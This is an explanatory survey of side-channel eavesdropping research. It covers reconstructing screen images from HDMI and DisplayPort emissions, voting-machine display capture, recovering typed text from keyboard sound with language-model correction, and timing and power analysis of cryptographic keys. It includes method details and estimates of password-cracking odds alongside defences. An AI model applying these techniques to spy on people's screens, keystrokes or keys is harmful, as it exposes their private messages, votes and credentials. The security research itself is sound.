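Here x[n] is the nth sample, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, needed because each sample records the wave's phase as well as its strength. In *Fast Frame Rate Estimation in Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks on Public Systems*, Isaluski, Teodoro and colleagues (2026) recorded a 1280×720 monitor at 54 million samples a second. The best match came at 0.016667 seconds, or 900,000 samples, which is one frame at 60 Hz. Dividing those samples by 750 lines gives 1,200 samples per line. Software can then cut the stream into rows of 1,200 and stack them into a picture, where a band of blank pixels shows the edges. The standard calculation took 0.67 seconds, and 0.30 seconds when the attacker knew the resolution and had only four standard refresh rates to check.

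A single frame is often too noisy to read, so attackers average many. Suppose every frame contains the same signal of amplitude A plus fresh noise of power σ². Averaging N frames leaves the signal unchanged, while the noise partly cancels and its power falls to σ²/N. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes

N × A²/σ²

Averaging 30 frames, which takes half a second at 60 Hz, improves the signal-to-noise ratio 30-fold, or by about 15 decibels (10 dB is a factor of ten in power). In open space, power falls with the square of distance, so this gain would let the attacker work from about 5.5 times as far away.

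The frames have to line up precisely. If the attacker's estimate of the frame length is wrong by half a sample, the last of 30 frames will be about 20 pixels out of place and the text will smear. The full 30-fold gain also requires coherent averaging, in which the phases of the radio waves match. Earlier attacks usually extracted the signal's strength first and averaged that. Erdeljan and Kuhn (2024) point out in *Benefits of Coherent Demodulation for Eavesdropping on HDMI Emissions* that this discards useful phase information. Strengths are never negative, so the noise can't cancel as it does in coherent averaging.

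Averaging works only while the picture stays the same. If Bob switches to another document halfway through the half second, the average contains both texts, each at half its amplitude and a quarter of its power. If he is watching a video or scrolling quickly, the average combines as many as 30 different pictures. A document that someone is reading, or a chat that stays on screen for several seconds, is a much better target. Typing usually changes only a small part of the screen, so the rest can still be averaged.

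### From cathode-ray tubes to flat panels

According to Kuhn, Wim van Eck's 1985 demonstration used no digital processing, only a television set in which he had replaced the circuits that time the lines and frames with oscillators he could adjust by hand. When their rates matched the target's, a readable picture appeared. The target was a cathode-ray tube, which amplifies the video signal about 100 times to control its electron beam. Flat panels do not need this amplification, and Kuhn found a widespread belief that they posed no such risk.

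Kuhn tested a Toshiba laptop in an ordinary office building where more than a hundred other computers were running. From 3 metres away in the same room, text from the laptop's startup screen was readable in a single frame, and averaging 16 frames made it clearer. He then moved the antenna to another office about 10 metres away, behind three plasterboard walls. Twelve frames, recorded in 160 milliseconds, gave an easily readable terminal window. The signal had lost 18 dB. He attributed about 10 dB of that to distance and 2–3 dB to each wall. He worked out the exact frame rate from the recording, starting from a rough estimate. His receiver was a specialist instrument, designed for a confidential TEMPEST measurement standard.

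A small probe held near the laptop showed that the signal came from the cable running through the hinge, and that the panel itself emitted little. The cable was about 30 centimetres of twisted wire pairs, in a design meant to minimise radio interference. Kuhn had earlier shown that a fast light sensor could recover text from the flicker of a cathode-ray tube, even after the light had bounced off a nearby surface. Liquid-crystal panels avoid this weakness because they update a whole row at once, which makes it impractical to separate the pixels by their flicker.

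### What HDMI's encoding does to the picture

HDMI, like the older DVI connection, turns each 8-bit colour value into a 10-bit word. The first step replaces the bits with a running XOR or its inverse, whichever produces fewer changes between neighbouring bits, and a ninth bit records the choice. The second step inverts the first eight bits if that helps balance the total numbers of 0s and 1s, and a tenth bit records whether they were inverted.

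In a black pixel, each colour has the value 00000000, which the encoder can send as 0000000010, with eight more 0s than 1s, or as 1111111111, with ten more 1s than 0s. To balance the 0s and 1s, it sends the first code five times and the second four times in every nine pixels. White pixels likewise alternate between 0000000001 and 1111111100, in a cycle of seven. An eavesdropper therefore sees a plain area of one colour as stripes, and sees ordinary text with less contrast than it has on the screen because the codes for black and white are rather similar.

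Kuhn measured the effect on a DVI cable at 3 metres. Black-on-white text gave a considerably weaker signal than colours he had chosen to make eavesdropping easier, or was noticeable only at another frequency. The best pair for an eavesdropper was the values 10 and 55 in hexadecimal, whose encoded words contain five 0s and five 1s and therefore never need balancing. DVI's encoding made reception noticeably worse than from the laptop's simpler link but did not prevent it.

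### Deep-TEMPEST

A receiver fast enough to pick out every bit would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Fernández and colleagues used a cheaper one that took at most 50 million samples a second, so each sample blended dozens of bits and the exact sequence was lost. They trained a neural network to estimate the most plausible picture, given what computer screens usually look like. The training data included 882 real recordings, each paired with the picture that was on the screen, and 1,738 simulated ones.

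The target was a 1600×900 monitor, and the radio was tuned to the third harmonic, 324 MHz. The antenna was "somewhat close" to the cable, which corresponds to a scenario in which an attacker hides a small antenna near the computer. The team measured the character error rate by running text-recognition software on the original and recovered pictures and comparing the results:

| Method | Character error rate on real recordings |
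|---|---|
| Existing open-source software, no network | 92.2% |
| Network trained only on simulations | 49.4% |
| Network trained on real recordings, signal strength only | 43.6% |
| Network trained on real recordings, strength and phase | 35.3% |
| Trained on simulations, then on all the real training recordings | 29.8% |

The simulations saved most of the fieldwork. With only a tenth of the real recordings, the combined method still reached 35.0%.

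Fernández and colleagues argue that a person could work out most of the remaining text from context. That seems right for ordinary prose, but context wouldn't help with a code or password. If errors were independent and affected 30% of characters, a six-digit login code would be read correctly about 12% of the time and a random twelve-character password about 1% of the time. The network also did poorly on symbols that were rare in its training data, such as π.

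The network makes more errors when conditions differ from those it was trained on. In one test at 1280×720, the error rate rose to 50%. On simulated data, unfamiliar fonts raised it from about 30% to 48.7%, though brief retraining with 500 extra samples brought it back to 29.8%. An attacker who knows the target's resolution could train a network for it, and one who doesn't could train several, since the number of standard resolutions is limited. The experiment shows that better software can recover much more from the same cheap radio, but it did not test whether software can compensate for greater distance.

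### Six frequency bands at 12 metres

Erdeljan and Kuhn (2025), in *Multiband Pixel Colour Classification from HDMI Emissions*, tried to recover more of the transmitted bits. HDMI sends ten bits per pixel on each colour channel, so the full signal repeats only at every tenth harmonic of the pixel rate. The harmonics in between show the same picture, but each contains different information about the 10-bit words, so two colours that look identical in one band may differ in another.

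The target was a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, connected to a monitor by a 2-metre cable. The antenna stood 12 metres away in the corridor of an unshielded office building. Erdeljan and Kuhn made six recordings, centred 25 MHz apart from 325 to 450 MHz, and processed them in four steps:

1. They estimated the pixel rate from each recording's autocorrelation and coherently averaged 30 frames. Over 30 frames, a wave at 325 MHz goes through more than 160 million cycles, so the estimate has to be accurate to better than one part in a billion.
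2. They aligned the six averaged pictures, using the frequencies that neighbouring recordings shared.
3. They described each pixel by 18 numbers, three from each band, and grouped pixels whose numbers were close. Each group probably corresponds to one combination of 10-bit words.
4. They looked for groups that kept following one another in a loop, as the two words for black do, and merged them into one colour.

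After the fourth step, the words "vaneck.txt" and "Wastebasket", previously hidden by stripes, were readable. Three bands worked almost as well as six. Erdeljan and Kuhn call the results "far from perfect", although the test conditions were favourable. The 640×480 picture had a pixel rate of 25.2 MHz, less than the 40 MHz bandwidth their laboratory signal analyser could record. A 1920×1080 picture has a pixel rate of 148.5 MHz.

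DisplayPort, a newer connection, scrambles its data by combining it with a long pseudo-random sequence, so older methods produce pictures that look like random noise. However, the scrambler has no secret key, and an attacker who works out its timing can generate the same sequence. Erdeljan did this in a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Eavesdropping risks of the DisplayPort video interface*, and recovered clearly readable text from 8 metres away. The attacker first had to know which few colours were on the screen, but a later version of the attack could list likely colours by itself. The recordings that accompany Erdeljan and Kuhn's *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on DisplayPort* (2026) were made from 5 and 8 metres away, with an 800×600 test image.

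### Brazilian voting machines

In 2026 a group based at the Federal University of Technology – Paraná published four papers on whether an eavesdropper could read votes from Brazil's electronic voting machines. The experiments used ordinary monitors, not real voting machines, to display the official voting interface, which the electoral authority publishes for training. In one of the four, the timing study, Isaluski and colleagues placed their antenna about 20 centimetres from the monitor.

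Teodoro, Vieira and Queiroz (2026), in *Demo*, argue that the attacker is helped by public procurement documents that give the screen resolution, an interface with high contrast and little text, and polling rooms with few other electronic devices to cause interference. They captured the interface through a masonry wall. Hyeda, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter-Ballot Linking*, put an ordinary television antenna about 45 centimetres from a monitor, on the other side of a masonry wall. They tried the first five harmonics for about two seconds each and, at 371.25 MHz, could read the candidate number 91 in live video. In their scenario, an accomplice in the queue reports when a particular voter enters the booth, so the eavesdropper knows whose vote is on the screen.

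Brito, Teodoro and colleagues (2026), in *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?*, recovered legible numbers from about 1 metre away through a wall and from under half a metre in the open. They got nothing intelligible at greater distances or through more walls. Brazil's specifications for its newer voting machines limit emissions so that an attack should be infeasible beyond half a metre. The experiment used a shop-bought monitor, which does not have to meet that limit, so the through-wall results may not apply to those machines. Hyeda and colleagues plan to apply to test a real machine at the electoral authority's next public security trial, expected in 2027.

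The closest evidence from real equipment comes from a Dutch test of a Nedap voting machine. Hyeda and colleagues recount that Gonggrijp and Hengeveld showed, in a 2007 paper, that the machine's radio signals could reveal information about voters' choices. Without reconstructing the picture on the screen, they found clues in how the display refreshed and in a burst of display data that differed between candidates. When a secret has only a few possible values, an attacker can learn it from much less information than a readable picture requires.

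### Injecting radio energy

Some signals change too slowly to radiate well. Sound in a headphone cable varies at most 20,000 times a second, and at such frequencies a cable is far too short to be an effective antenna. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, got around this by transmitting a steady radio wave at the target. Components such as amplifiers are slightly non-linear, which means that their output includes a term proportional to the square of their input. When the input is the secret signal plus the injected wave, that term is

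(secret + wave)² = secret² + wave² + 2 × secret × wave

The last part is the injected wave with its strength varying in step with the secret. It radiates as easily as the wave itself, and the attacker can make it stronger by transmitting more power.

Yan and colleagues tested headphones, a desk phone, fans and lamps, but not screens. Their attacker first practises on a device of the same model to find the best frequency, then uses a software-defined radio to transmit and a spectrum analyser to receive. With about 60 milliwatts, they could detect a test tone from the headphones that worked best at up to 6 metres. Speech was harder to recover, and at 5 metres recognition software got only 4.4% of the words right. With a $415 amplifier that raised the power to 10 watts, they recovered audible speech at up to 30 metres. They also recovered intelligible speech through a 30-centimetre concrete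 wall, from over a metre away. Encrypting the call doesn't protect against this attack, because the headphones have to play the decrypted sound. But unlike a passive eavesdropper, the attacker has to transmit, so a defender can look for the signal.

An attacker with physical access can also attach a small reflector to a wire, so that the data changes how the wire reflects an incoming radio wave. The US National Security Agency's RAGEMASTER implant used this method on VGA cables. In *Reflecthernet*, Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026) built a reflector for network cables from two diodes and two resistors, and recovered nearly all the data at 3 metres in an office. A reflector on a network cable yields only ciphertext if the traffic is encrypted, but one on a video cable still yields plaintext.

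### Comparing the conditions

| Experiment | Target | Distance | Receiver | Known in advance | What was readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Laptop, 800×600 | 3 m, and 10 m through three walls | Specialist TEMPEST receiver | Approximate frame rate | Startup and terminal text |
| Fernández and colleagues | HDMI monitor, 1600×900 | Close to the cable | Software-defined radio | Resolution, with training on the same set-up | About 70% of characters |
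| Erdeljan and Kuhn | HDMI monitor, 640×480 | 12 m | Laboratory signal analyser | Video mode | Some labels and file names |
| Erdeljan | DisplayPort | 8 m | Software-defined radio | Scrambling method, and at first the colours | Clear text |
| Hyeda and colleagues | Monitor imitating a voting machine | 45 cm through a wall | Software-defined radio, TV antenna | Resolution and interface | Candidate number |
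| Brito and colleagues | Monitor imitating a voting machine | 1 m through a wall | Software-defined radio, TV antenna | Resolution and interface | Candidate number |

The longer distances in the table mostly come from expert teams using good equipment on low-resolution pictures. Inexpensive radios with television antennas worked at about a metre or less. Fernández and colleagues cite a 2020 conference paper by De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch whose title reports reading a high-definition display from 80 metres, so 12 metres should not be treated as a limit. Few uses against real targets are known, so the public evidence about range comes mainly from laboratory work.

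### Defences

None of these experiments measured a computer with military-grade shielding, and the official TEMPEST limits are secret. Kuhn reports anecdotal evidence that they are several orders of magnitude stricter than civilian interference rules. A shield that cut emissions by 40 dB would shorten an attacker's range about a hundredfold in open space, from 10 metres to 10 centimetres. Ordinary walls help much less. Plasterboard, for example, cuts the signal by 2 to 3 dB. Doubling the distance weakens the signal by 6 dB, but the attacker can make up for this by averaging four times as many frames if the picture stays still. Brito and colleagues recommend keeping voting machines away from walls that border unsupervised spaces, which costs nothing.

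Yan and colleagues found that twisting a speaker's two wires together to protect against injected signals reduced the leak by 10.7 dB. They warn that shielding and filters only weaken the attack, since the attacker can compensate by transmitting more power. In their model, doubling the range takes sixteen times the power.

Kuhn and Anderson showed in 1998 that smoothing the edges of letters could protect text on cathode-ray tubes, because sharp edges produce the high frequencies that radiate best. This probably works less well on digital links, where every intermediate shade of grey has its own bit pattern. Kuhn also searched for pairs of colours that an eavesdropper could not tell apart on a laptop. Text in some of these pairs had practically no contrast at 350 MHz but became readable when he tuned to 285 MHz.

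He concluded that the only effective software defence for that laptop was to fill the less important bits of each colour with random values. The random pattern stays on the screen with the text, so it repeats in every frame and averaging can't remove it. The software has to choose new random bits each time it draws a character, because reusing the same pattern for every "e" would make the letters easier to recognise. On DVI, fewer random bits are enough because the encoding turns small changes in colour into large changes in the signal.

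Deep-TEMPEST includes two similar tests. Noise too faint for a user to notice made most of the recovered text illegible in one example, and a grey gradient behind the text made recovery fail completely. Both tests used a network that had not been trained on such images. Retraining had quickly solved the same problem with unfamiliar fonts and might also solve it for faint noise, so this evidence is weaker than Kuhn's.

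HDCP, a copy-protection system for films, encrypts the video signal between the player and the screen. In 2004, when it was still under development, Kuhn expected it to make the cable's emissions unreadable. He thought even a weak key exchange would probably suffice against an eavesdropper with a noisy signal. He also suggested displays that store the picture themselves, so that the cable carries data only when something changes and the attacker has no repeating signal to average. Even with an encrypted cable, the monitor has to decrypt the picture and send it to the panel over internal wiring. In Kuhn's laptop, the readable signal came from the wiring to the panel.

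## Experiments that recover typed text from keyboard sound

A phone on the next table can record the sound of Alice typing "meet at six" on a laptop, and during a video call her own microphone may send the sound to the attacker. Software then works out which keys she probably pressed. Separate attacks use the sounds that processors emit, or network traffic that can reveal when someone presses a key.

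### Why keys sound different

A keypress is several small impacts in quick succession. The keycap goes down, the switch closes, the keycap hits the laptop's body, and the key makes a second, softer click on its way up. In *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, a master's thesis at IIIT-Delhi, Maurya (2026) explains that the same key on the same laptop sounds much the same each time. Neighbouring keys sound alike because their vibrations take similar paths through the laptop's body.

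The laptop, the room and the microphone all change the sound. Maurya writes the recording as

x = h ∗ s

where s is the sound of the keypress on its own and h describes everything that changes it on the way. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and scaled copies of s, much as echoes do. The attacker wants s but only has x. Software trained on one laptop learns every key with that laptop's h mixed in, so it may fail on another.

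### From recording to text

The attacker first cuts the recording into keystrokes. Software measures the sound's energy and marks a keystroke wherever the energy passes a threshold. Maurya keeps the 60 milliseconds before each keypress and the 200 after it. A fast typist may hit the next key within that time, so the clips can overlap.

Each clip then becomes a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other, in which brightness shows strength. Researchers usually space the frequencies on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

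mel(f) = 2595 × log10(1 + f/700)

On this scale, the range from 200 to 400 Hz takes up about nine times as much of the picture as the range from 8,000 to 8,200 Hz. This suits the task because most of the useful detail in a keystroke is at lower frequencies. A neural network designed to classify images can then assign a probability to each key.

In the last step, a language model corrects the result. Maurya's software gives each candidate text the score

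sum of log P(key | sound) + λ × log P(text)

and keeps the text with the highest score. The first part measures how well the text fits the sound, the second measures how plausible it is as language, and λ, which Maurya sets to 0.4, controls the balance. Suppose the network gives the "s" in "six" a probability of 40% and the neighbouring "a" 50%. With natural logarithms, "aix" leads by 0.22 on sound. If the language model considers "meet at six" a thousand times likelier than "meet at aix", that is worth 0.4 × log 1000, or about 2.8, and "six" wins easily. The language model would help much less if Alice had typed "meet at 6", because 7 is the next key along and an equally plausible time.

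### The first experiments

Maurya traces the modern research to Asonov and Agrawal's *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2004). They trained a neural network on the frequencies in keystroke sounds, each labelled with the key pressed, and it could then identify new keystrokes. The method also worked on a telephone and an ATM keypad. An attacker using it needs labelled recordings, preferably from the victim's own keyboard, and may be unable to get them.

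A year later, Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar showed in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited* how to recover typed text without labeled keystrokes. Their software grouped keystrokes that sounded alike. If each group matched exactly one key, the recording would be a simple substitution cipher, which the attacker could solve using the patterns of English. For example, the most common group would probably be the space bar, and "meet" would appear as a four-letter word with a double letter in the middle. In practice, a group may contain several keys, and one key may appear in several groups. Zhuang and colleagues therefore used a hidden Markov model, which combines the probability that one letter follows another with the probability that each key lands in each group. They then used spelling and grammar rules to remove more of the errors.

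They then used the recovered text as labels to train an ordinary classifier that identifies keys by sound alone. An attacker could therefore train one on the sound of Alice typing emails and then use it on a random password that she types on the same keyboard.

### 95% accuracy on one laptop

In *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*, Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023) reported that their neural network identified 95% of keypresses recorded by an iPhone placed 17 centimetres from the laptop, and 93% of those recorded through Zoom. Researchers usually try to beat these figures in later studies.

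Both figures come from a single 16-inch MacBook Pro. The experiment recorded 25 presses of each of 36 keys, the letters and digits, with varying fingers and force. This gave 900 presses for each recording method, and the test used 180 of them. Harrison and colleagues do not say how many people typed. An accuracy of 95% on 180 presses means nine mistakes, and five of those were one key away from the right one. With so few presses, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%, so the gap between phone and Zoom, about four presses, is weak evidence that one method is more accurate.

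This experiment used repeated presses of single keys, not typed words. All 25 presses of a key were made in a row in one continuous recording, and presses from the same recording went into both training and testing, so the network could have learned some differences between recordings as well as between keys. The Zoom call had one participant, whose own computer made the recording, so the sound did not have to reach another caller. Zoom's noise suppression was on its lowest setting. The software that split up the Zoom recordings adjusted its threshold until it found the correct number of presses, which a real attacker would not know.

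Ayati, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable*, trained a similar network five times on the same recordings and averaged between 96% and 97% accuracy on both the phone and Zoom recordings. The result is therefore repeatable, but it covers only one keyboard.

### Keyboards the software was not trained on

Harrison and colleagues suggested that an attack on one MacBook could work on many, since the models sold at any one time share a keyboard design, but they did not test this on a second machine. An earlier study they cite, by Bai, Liu and Song (2021), found that accuracy fell from 91.2% to 72.25% when the victim and keyboard were unknown.

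Maurya ran a broader test, with 53 people and 37 laptop keyboards. Four existing networks identified 88% to 95% of keypresses on keyboards in the training data, but only 48% to 58% on new ones. Each network's accuracy fell by 37 to 41 percentage points. For a network of the kind Harrison and colleagues used, it fell from 90.7% to 49.6%.

Maurya's own method, which also appears in the conference paper *DECKER* (2026), tries to remove the laptop's effect on the sound, h, from the recording. A filter learns to cancel the laptop's resonances, and the training software adds random artificial resonances to imitate unrecorded laptops. A second network is trained to identify the keyboard from the first network's output, and the first is penalised whenever the second succeeds. The first network is also trained to give similar output for the same key on different keyboards. The full method was 98.9%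 accurate on familiar keyboards and 81.3% accurate on new ones. Without the filter, accuracy on new keyboards dropped to 63.7%.

The filter does not remove all of the laptop's signature. A separate classifier could still identify the keyboard 21.7% of the time, down from 94.2%, compared with about 3% for random guessing among 37 keyboards. The software also had the exact time of every keypress because a web page had logged it, and an eavesdropper would lack that information. When Maurya shifted those times at random by up to 20 milliseconds, accuracy on new keyboards fell to 75.4%.

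Another approach is to locate the key instead of recognising its sound. Harrison and colleagues describe an attack that used several phones, each with two microphones, and compared when the sound reached each one. It correctly identified more than 72% of keystrokes. The timing has to be very precise because keys are only about 19 millimetres apart. Moving one key along changes the difference in arrival times at two microphones by at most about 0.11 milliseconds, or five samples of an ordinary recording.

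### Learning the keyboard from the victim's own typing

An attacker can also avoid the problem of unfamiliar keyboards by updating the method of Zhuang and colleagues, which needs no other keyboard to learn from. Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, start with groups of similar sounds and estimate for each group how likely it is to be each letter. A small language model then predicts every letter from the text on both sides of it. For each keystroke it receives a weighted mixture of the possible letters, so an early wrong guess does less damage. A large language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, corrects the output. Where the two models roughly agree, the software accepts the text as labels, extends those labels to keystrokes that sound similar, and updates its table of probabilities M:

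new M = 0.2 × old M + 0.8 × M estimated from the latest text

It repeats this cycle 50 times.

Okada and colleagues tested the method on three business-style emails, each typed on four laptops with a smartphone beside them. They scored the recovered text by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct it, with 1 meaning a perfect copy. After 150 keystrokes the average score was 0.941, or about nine errors. At a typical speed of 185 keystrokes a minute, an attacker could record that many in less than 50 seconds. The older hidden Markov approach scored 0.397 on the same sounds, even with Gemini correcting its output, and reached only 0.732 after 400 keystrokes. Okada and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated how much information the sound contains because their decoding was weak, which seems right since all the methods worked from the same recordings.

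The attack needs a reasonable amount of text. With 100 keystrokes the average score was only 0.442, so "meet at six" would be far too short on its own, although the attacker could first learn the keyboard's sounds from a longer message. Someone also has to identify one press of the space bar by ear, and the attacker can use a graphical tool to correct keystrokes that the software missed or detected by mistake.

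Okada and colleagues also used a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations in solid objects. With the microphone on the same desk, 3 metres from the laptop, the method scored about 0.9 or better within 200 keystrokes. With it on the far side of a wall, the method needed 150 to 250 keystrokes. These tests took place in quiet rooms, at about 35 decibels. In a further test on one laptop, a steady hiss at 60 decibels hardly affected the desk microphone's score, but recorded voices at the same volume cut it to between 0.26 and 0.38. Through the wall, either kind of noise at 50 decibels ruined the attack. A quiet library therefore offers very little protection against this method, though a lively café may offer some. Soft desk mats and pads under the laptop should also weaken the vibrations.

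### Typing during calls

Calls let an attacker listen from anywhere, but the call software compresses and filters the sound. Maurya recorded typing through Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet, and tested six existing speech-processing networks. The best combination identified about 58% of keypresses on familiar keyboards and 51% on new ones, well below the 93% that Harrison and colleagues reported for one laptop. These tests didn't include the method that reached 81.3%, so they may understate what an attacker could do.

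Okada and colleagues did better by having an attacker join real calls and collect 200 to 250 keystrokes, which was usually enough for a score of about 0.9, but they had switched off noise suppression in all three programs. They say that strong suppression makes the attack less practical, and recommend that call software turn it on by default and warn users when it is off. Some forms of noise cancellation in Google Meet depend on the user's device or subscription. Muting the microphone while typing is simpler and removes the sound from the call altogether.

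Call software could also add its own sounds. Harrison and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Anand and Saxena in which fake keystrokes worked better than white noise, because software is good at removing white noise. In another study, randomly distorting the keystrokes made one kind of sound analysis no better than guessing but only slightly hindered another, so a designer who tests a defence against a single attack could easily overrate it.

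### How much a language model can correct

To measure the effect of noise, Ayati and colleagues assembled Harrison and colleagues' keypress recordings into 1,000 English sentences. The recordings did not include the space bar, so Ayati and colleagues assumed that the software would recognise spaces as often as other keys. They added random noise at three levels and used language models to correct the resulting text.

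At the medium noise level, about 85% of the characters were right. At that rate, a five-letter word is entirely correct only 44% of the time (0.85^5), and a run of several correct words is rare. The uncorrected text scored 0.08 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many runs of words two texts share. Correction by GPT-4o raised the score to 0.92. At the highest noise level, with about 70% of characters right, it raised the score from 0.02 to 0.64. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained specifically for this task, did almost as well, so an attacker doesn't need a large commercial model. *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models* (Park, Ayati and Cai, 2025) is an earlier version of the same study that added noise to the spectrograms instead of the sound. It should not count as separate evidence because it uses the same recordings.

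The random noise in these tests resembles a hiss. In experiments by Okada and colleagues, hiss interfered much less than voices did, so a noisy office could be harder for the attacker than the scores suggest.

Maurya also found that GPT-4 raised the share of sentences recovered without error on new keyboards from 42.6% to 72.8%. These figures are harder to interpret. If errors were independent, a 20-character sentence would be recovered perfectly only 1.6% of the time at 81.3% accuracy, so either the errors were concentrated in certain sentences or the accuracy and the share of perfect sentences were measured under different conditions. All the participants also typed the same paragraph, which begins with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". That sentence appears many times in language models' training data, and the models would probably help less with a private message.

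Correcting the recovered text with a language model also makes the remaining mistakes harder to notice. A wrong letter in the raw output usually looks wrong, but a language model tends to produce a fluent sentence even when some of the words are guesses. Names, times and amounts of money are the least reliable, because several readings can make equally good sense.

### Why passwords are different

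As with text recovered from a screen, an attacker can't use context to correct errors in a random password, so every character has to be right. If each key is identified correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of recovering a full 12-character password is p^12. The table also gives the chance of at most one mistake.

| Accuracy per key | Comparable result | All 12 right | At most one wrong |
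|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Harrison and colleagues, phone beside one laptop | 54% | 88% |
| 81.3% | Maurya's method, new keyboard | 8% | 31% |
| 60% | Slightly better than the best existing network Maurya tested on new keyboards | 0.2% | 2% |

The last column matters because attackers can often make more than one guess. If a 12-character password uses only the 36 letter and digit keys, 12 × 35 = 420 other passwords differ from the software's best guess in exactly one place. At 95% accuracy, an attacker who tries the best guess and then those 420 has an 88% chance of success.

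The software also ranks the possible keys for each keystroke, which helps when accuracy is lower. If the right key is always among the top five, a 12-character password has 5^12, or about 244 million, candidates. That is equivalent to a 28-bit key, compared with 79 bits for a random 12-character password drawn from the 94 printable characters. An attacker who has stolen an encrypted file and can test a thousand passwords a second could try every candidate in under three days, and would probably succeed sooner by starting with the likeliest. A website that locks the account after ten attempts would stop the same attacker almost immediately. However, Maurya's method had the right key in its top five only 95.7% of the time on new keyboards, which gives a 59% chance that all 12 lists include the right key.

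People type the same password repeatedly, so an attacker can combine several recordings. This should remove random errors, but it won't help if two keys consistently sound alike.

A language model does little to help recover random passwords. Maurya found that it raised the share of exact matches by 8 to 12 points for passwords people make up, and by no more than about 3 points for random ones. In a separate test on call recordings, the error rate with a language model was 8.1% for ordinary text and about 28% for random strings. Okada and colleagues did not try to recover random passwords because their method relies on the patterns of English. Ayati and colleagues warn that passphrases made of ordinary words are vulnerable for the same reason. Such passphrases are probably vulnerable even if the user picks the words at random from a list, since a few correct letters rule out most of the other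 words.

Capital letters used to be hard to recover from sound. Harrison and colleagues noted that none of the studies they surveyed could detect the release of the Shift key, so any letter typed after a press of Shift might or might not be a capital. Okada and colleagues have since detected all 12 presses and all 12 releases in a recording of one email. But the language model can predict where capitals usually go in an email, which it can't do for a random password.

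A password manager is a good defence because it fills in long random passwords without any typing. The user may still have to type a master password, but on many laptops a fingerprint can replace it most of the time. Passkeys remove the password entirely. The user's device signs a challenge from the website with a private key, so there is no password to overhear. If the user must type a password, a second factor, such as a code from another device, prevents an attacker from logging in with the password alone. Touch typing may also help a little. Harrison and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced recognition from 64% to 40%.

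Except for touch typing, these measures don't protect the message itself, because Alice still has to type "meet at six". She could use a touchscreen, which is much quieter, but in several studies researchers recovered touchscreen typing through the phone's own microphone after an attacker had taken control of it.

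## Experiments that extract secrets from timing, power and packet sizes

Alice's phone also handles secret keys that never appear on its screen or pass through its keyboard. Its chip has to compute with a key to encrypt, decrypt or sign anything. Researchers have recovered keys from how long the computation takes, how much power it draws or what sound the computer makes. They have also studied encrypted traffic without recovering keys, including conversations with AI chatbots.

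### Kocher's timing attack

The total running time of a square-and-multiply program depends on the number of 1s in the secret exponent and, slightly, on the numbers being multiplied. Without the second effect, the time would reveal only how many 1s the exponent has. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) uses this effect to work out the exponent bit by bit.

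The attacker needs total running times for many known inputs, all processed with the same exponent. Suppose the attacker already has the first few bits. They can repeat the device's first few steps for each input and calculate how long the next multiplication would take. If the next bit is 1, the device really did that multiplication, and inputs that make it slow should have slightly longer total times. If the bit is 0, the device skipped it and there should be no such relationship. Kocher writes the total time as

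T = e + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_w

where each t is the time for one step and e is mostly measurement error. Subtracting a correct prediction for one step removes a source of variation, so the variance of what remains falls by Var(t). A prediction based on a wrong guess is an unrelated number, and subtracting it raises the variance by Var(t). The attacker keeps the guess that leaves the smallest variance. Mistakes are easy to notice because later guesses stop reducing the variance, and the attacker can then go back.

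Kocher tried this on a 120 MHz Pentium computer with a 256-bit exponent. Each exponentiation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.235 milliseconds. Using the variance test on 250 timings, he picked the right guess over a wrong one in 88.5% of trials, compared with the 84% he had predicted for the first and hardest step. The analysis took only about four times as much computation as the victim's machine had done. However, he measured the times very accurately, and he tested individual steps instead of recovering a whole key.

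Random delays are a weak defence, for the same reason as noise in power analysis. In Kocher's example, an attack that needs 1,000 timings would need 10 million after the designer added delays with a standard deviation of a whole second. He recommended **blinding** instead. Before decrypting m with the secret exponent d, the device picks a random r and multiplies m by r^e, where e is the public exponent. It then computes

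(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r (mod n)

and divides by r to get the right answer. The attacker no longer knows which number the device is working on, so they can't predict the time of any step.

### Power analysis of commercial products

Differential power analysis recovers keys from a device's power consumption, even when its running time doesn't vary. In the 1999 paper that introduced it, Kocher and colleagues measured the current by putting a small resistor in the device's power line, and noted that a suitable digital sampler cost less than $400. One of their targets was a smart card running DES. Each of DES's eight S-boxes uses six key bits in a round, and the attacker can guess each set of six separately, which takes only 8 × 64 = 512 guesses. This gives 48 of the 56 key bits, and the attacker can find the other eight by trying all 256 possibilities.

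A single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the ordinary variation at that moment, but with 1,000 recordings the right guess stood out clearly. An automated version of the attack needed fewer than 15 recordings for most smart cards. An attacker can also use the method to work out how an unknown cipher operates.

Kocher and colleagues had by then extracted keys from almost 50 different products, which is stronger evidence than a result on a single test board. Some of the vulnerable products had already passed security reviews that analysed the data naively. The attacker must connect equipment to the device, so the attack is a serious threat to a stolen payment card but a much smaller one to a server in a locked room.

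### RSA keys from the sound of a laptop

In many computers, the components that regulate the processor's power supply emit a faint high-pitched whine. The sound changes with the processor's workload, but far too slowly to reveal individual instructions. A processor runs through billions of cycles a second, while most microphones record nothing above about 20,000 hertz. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer got around this in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (2014) by making the target repeat the same revealing operation many thousands of times.

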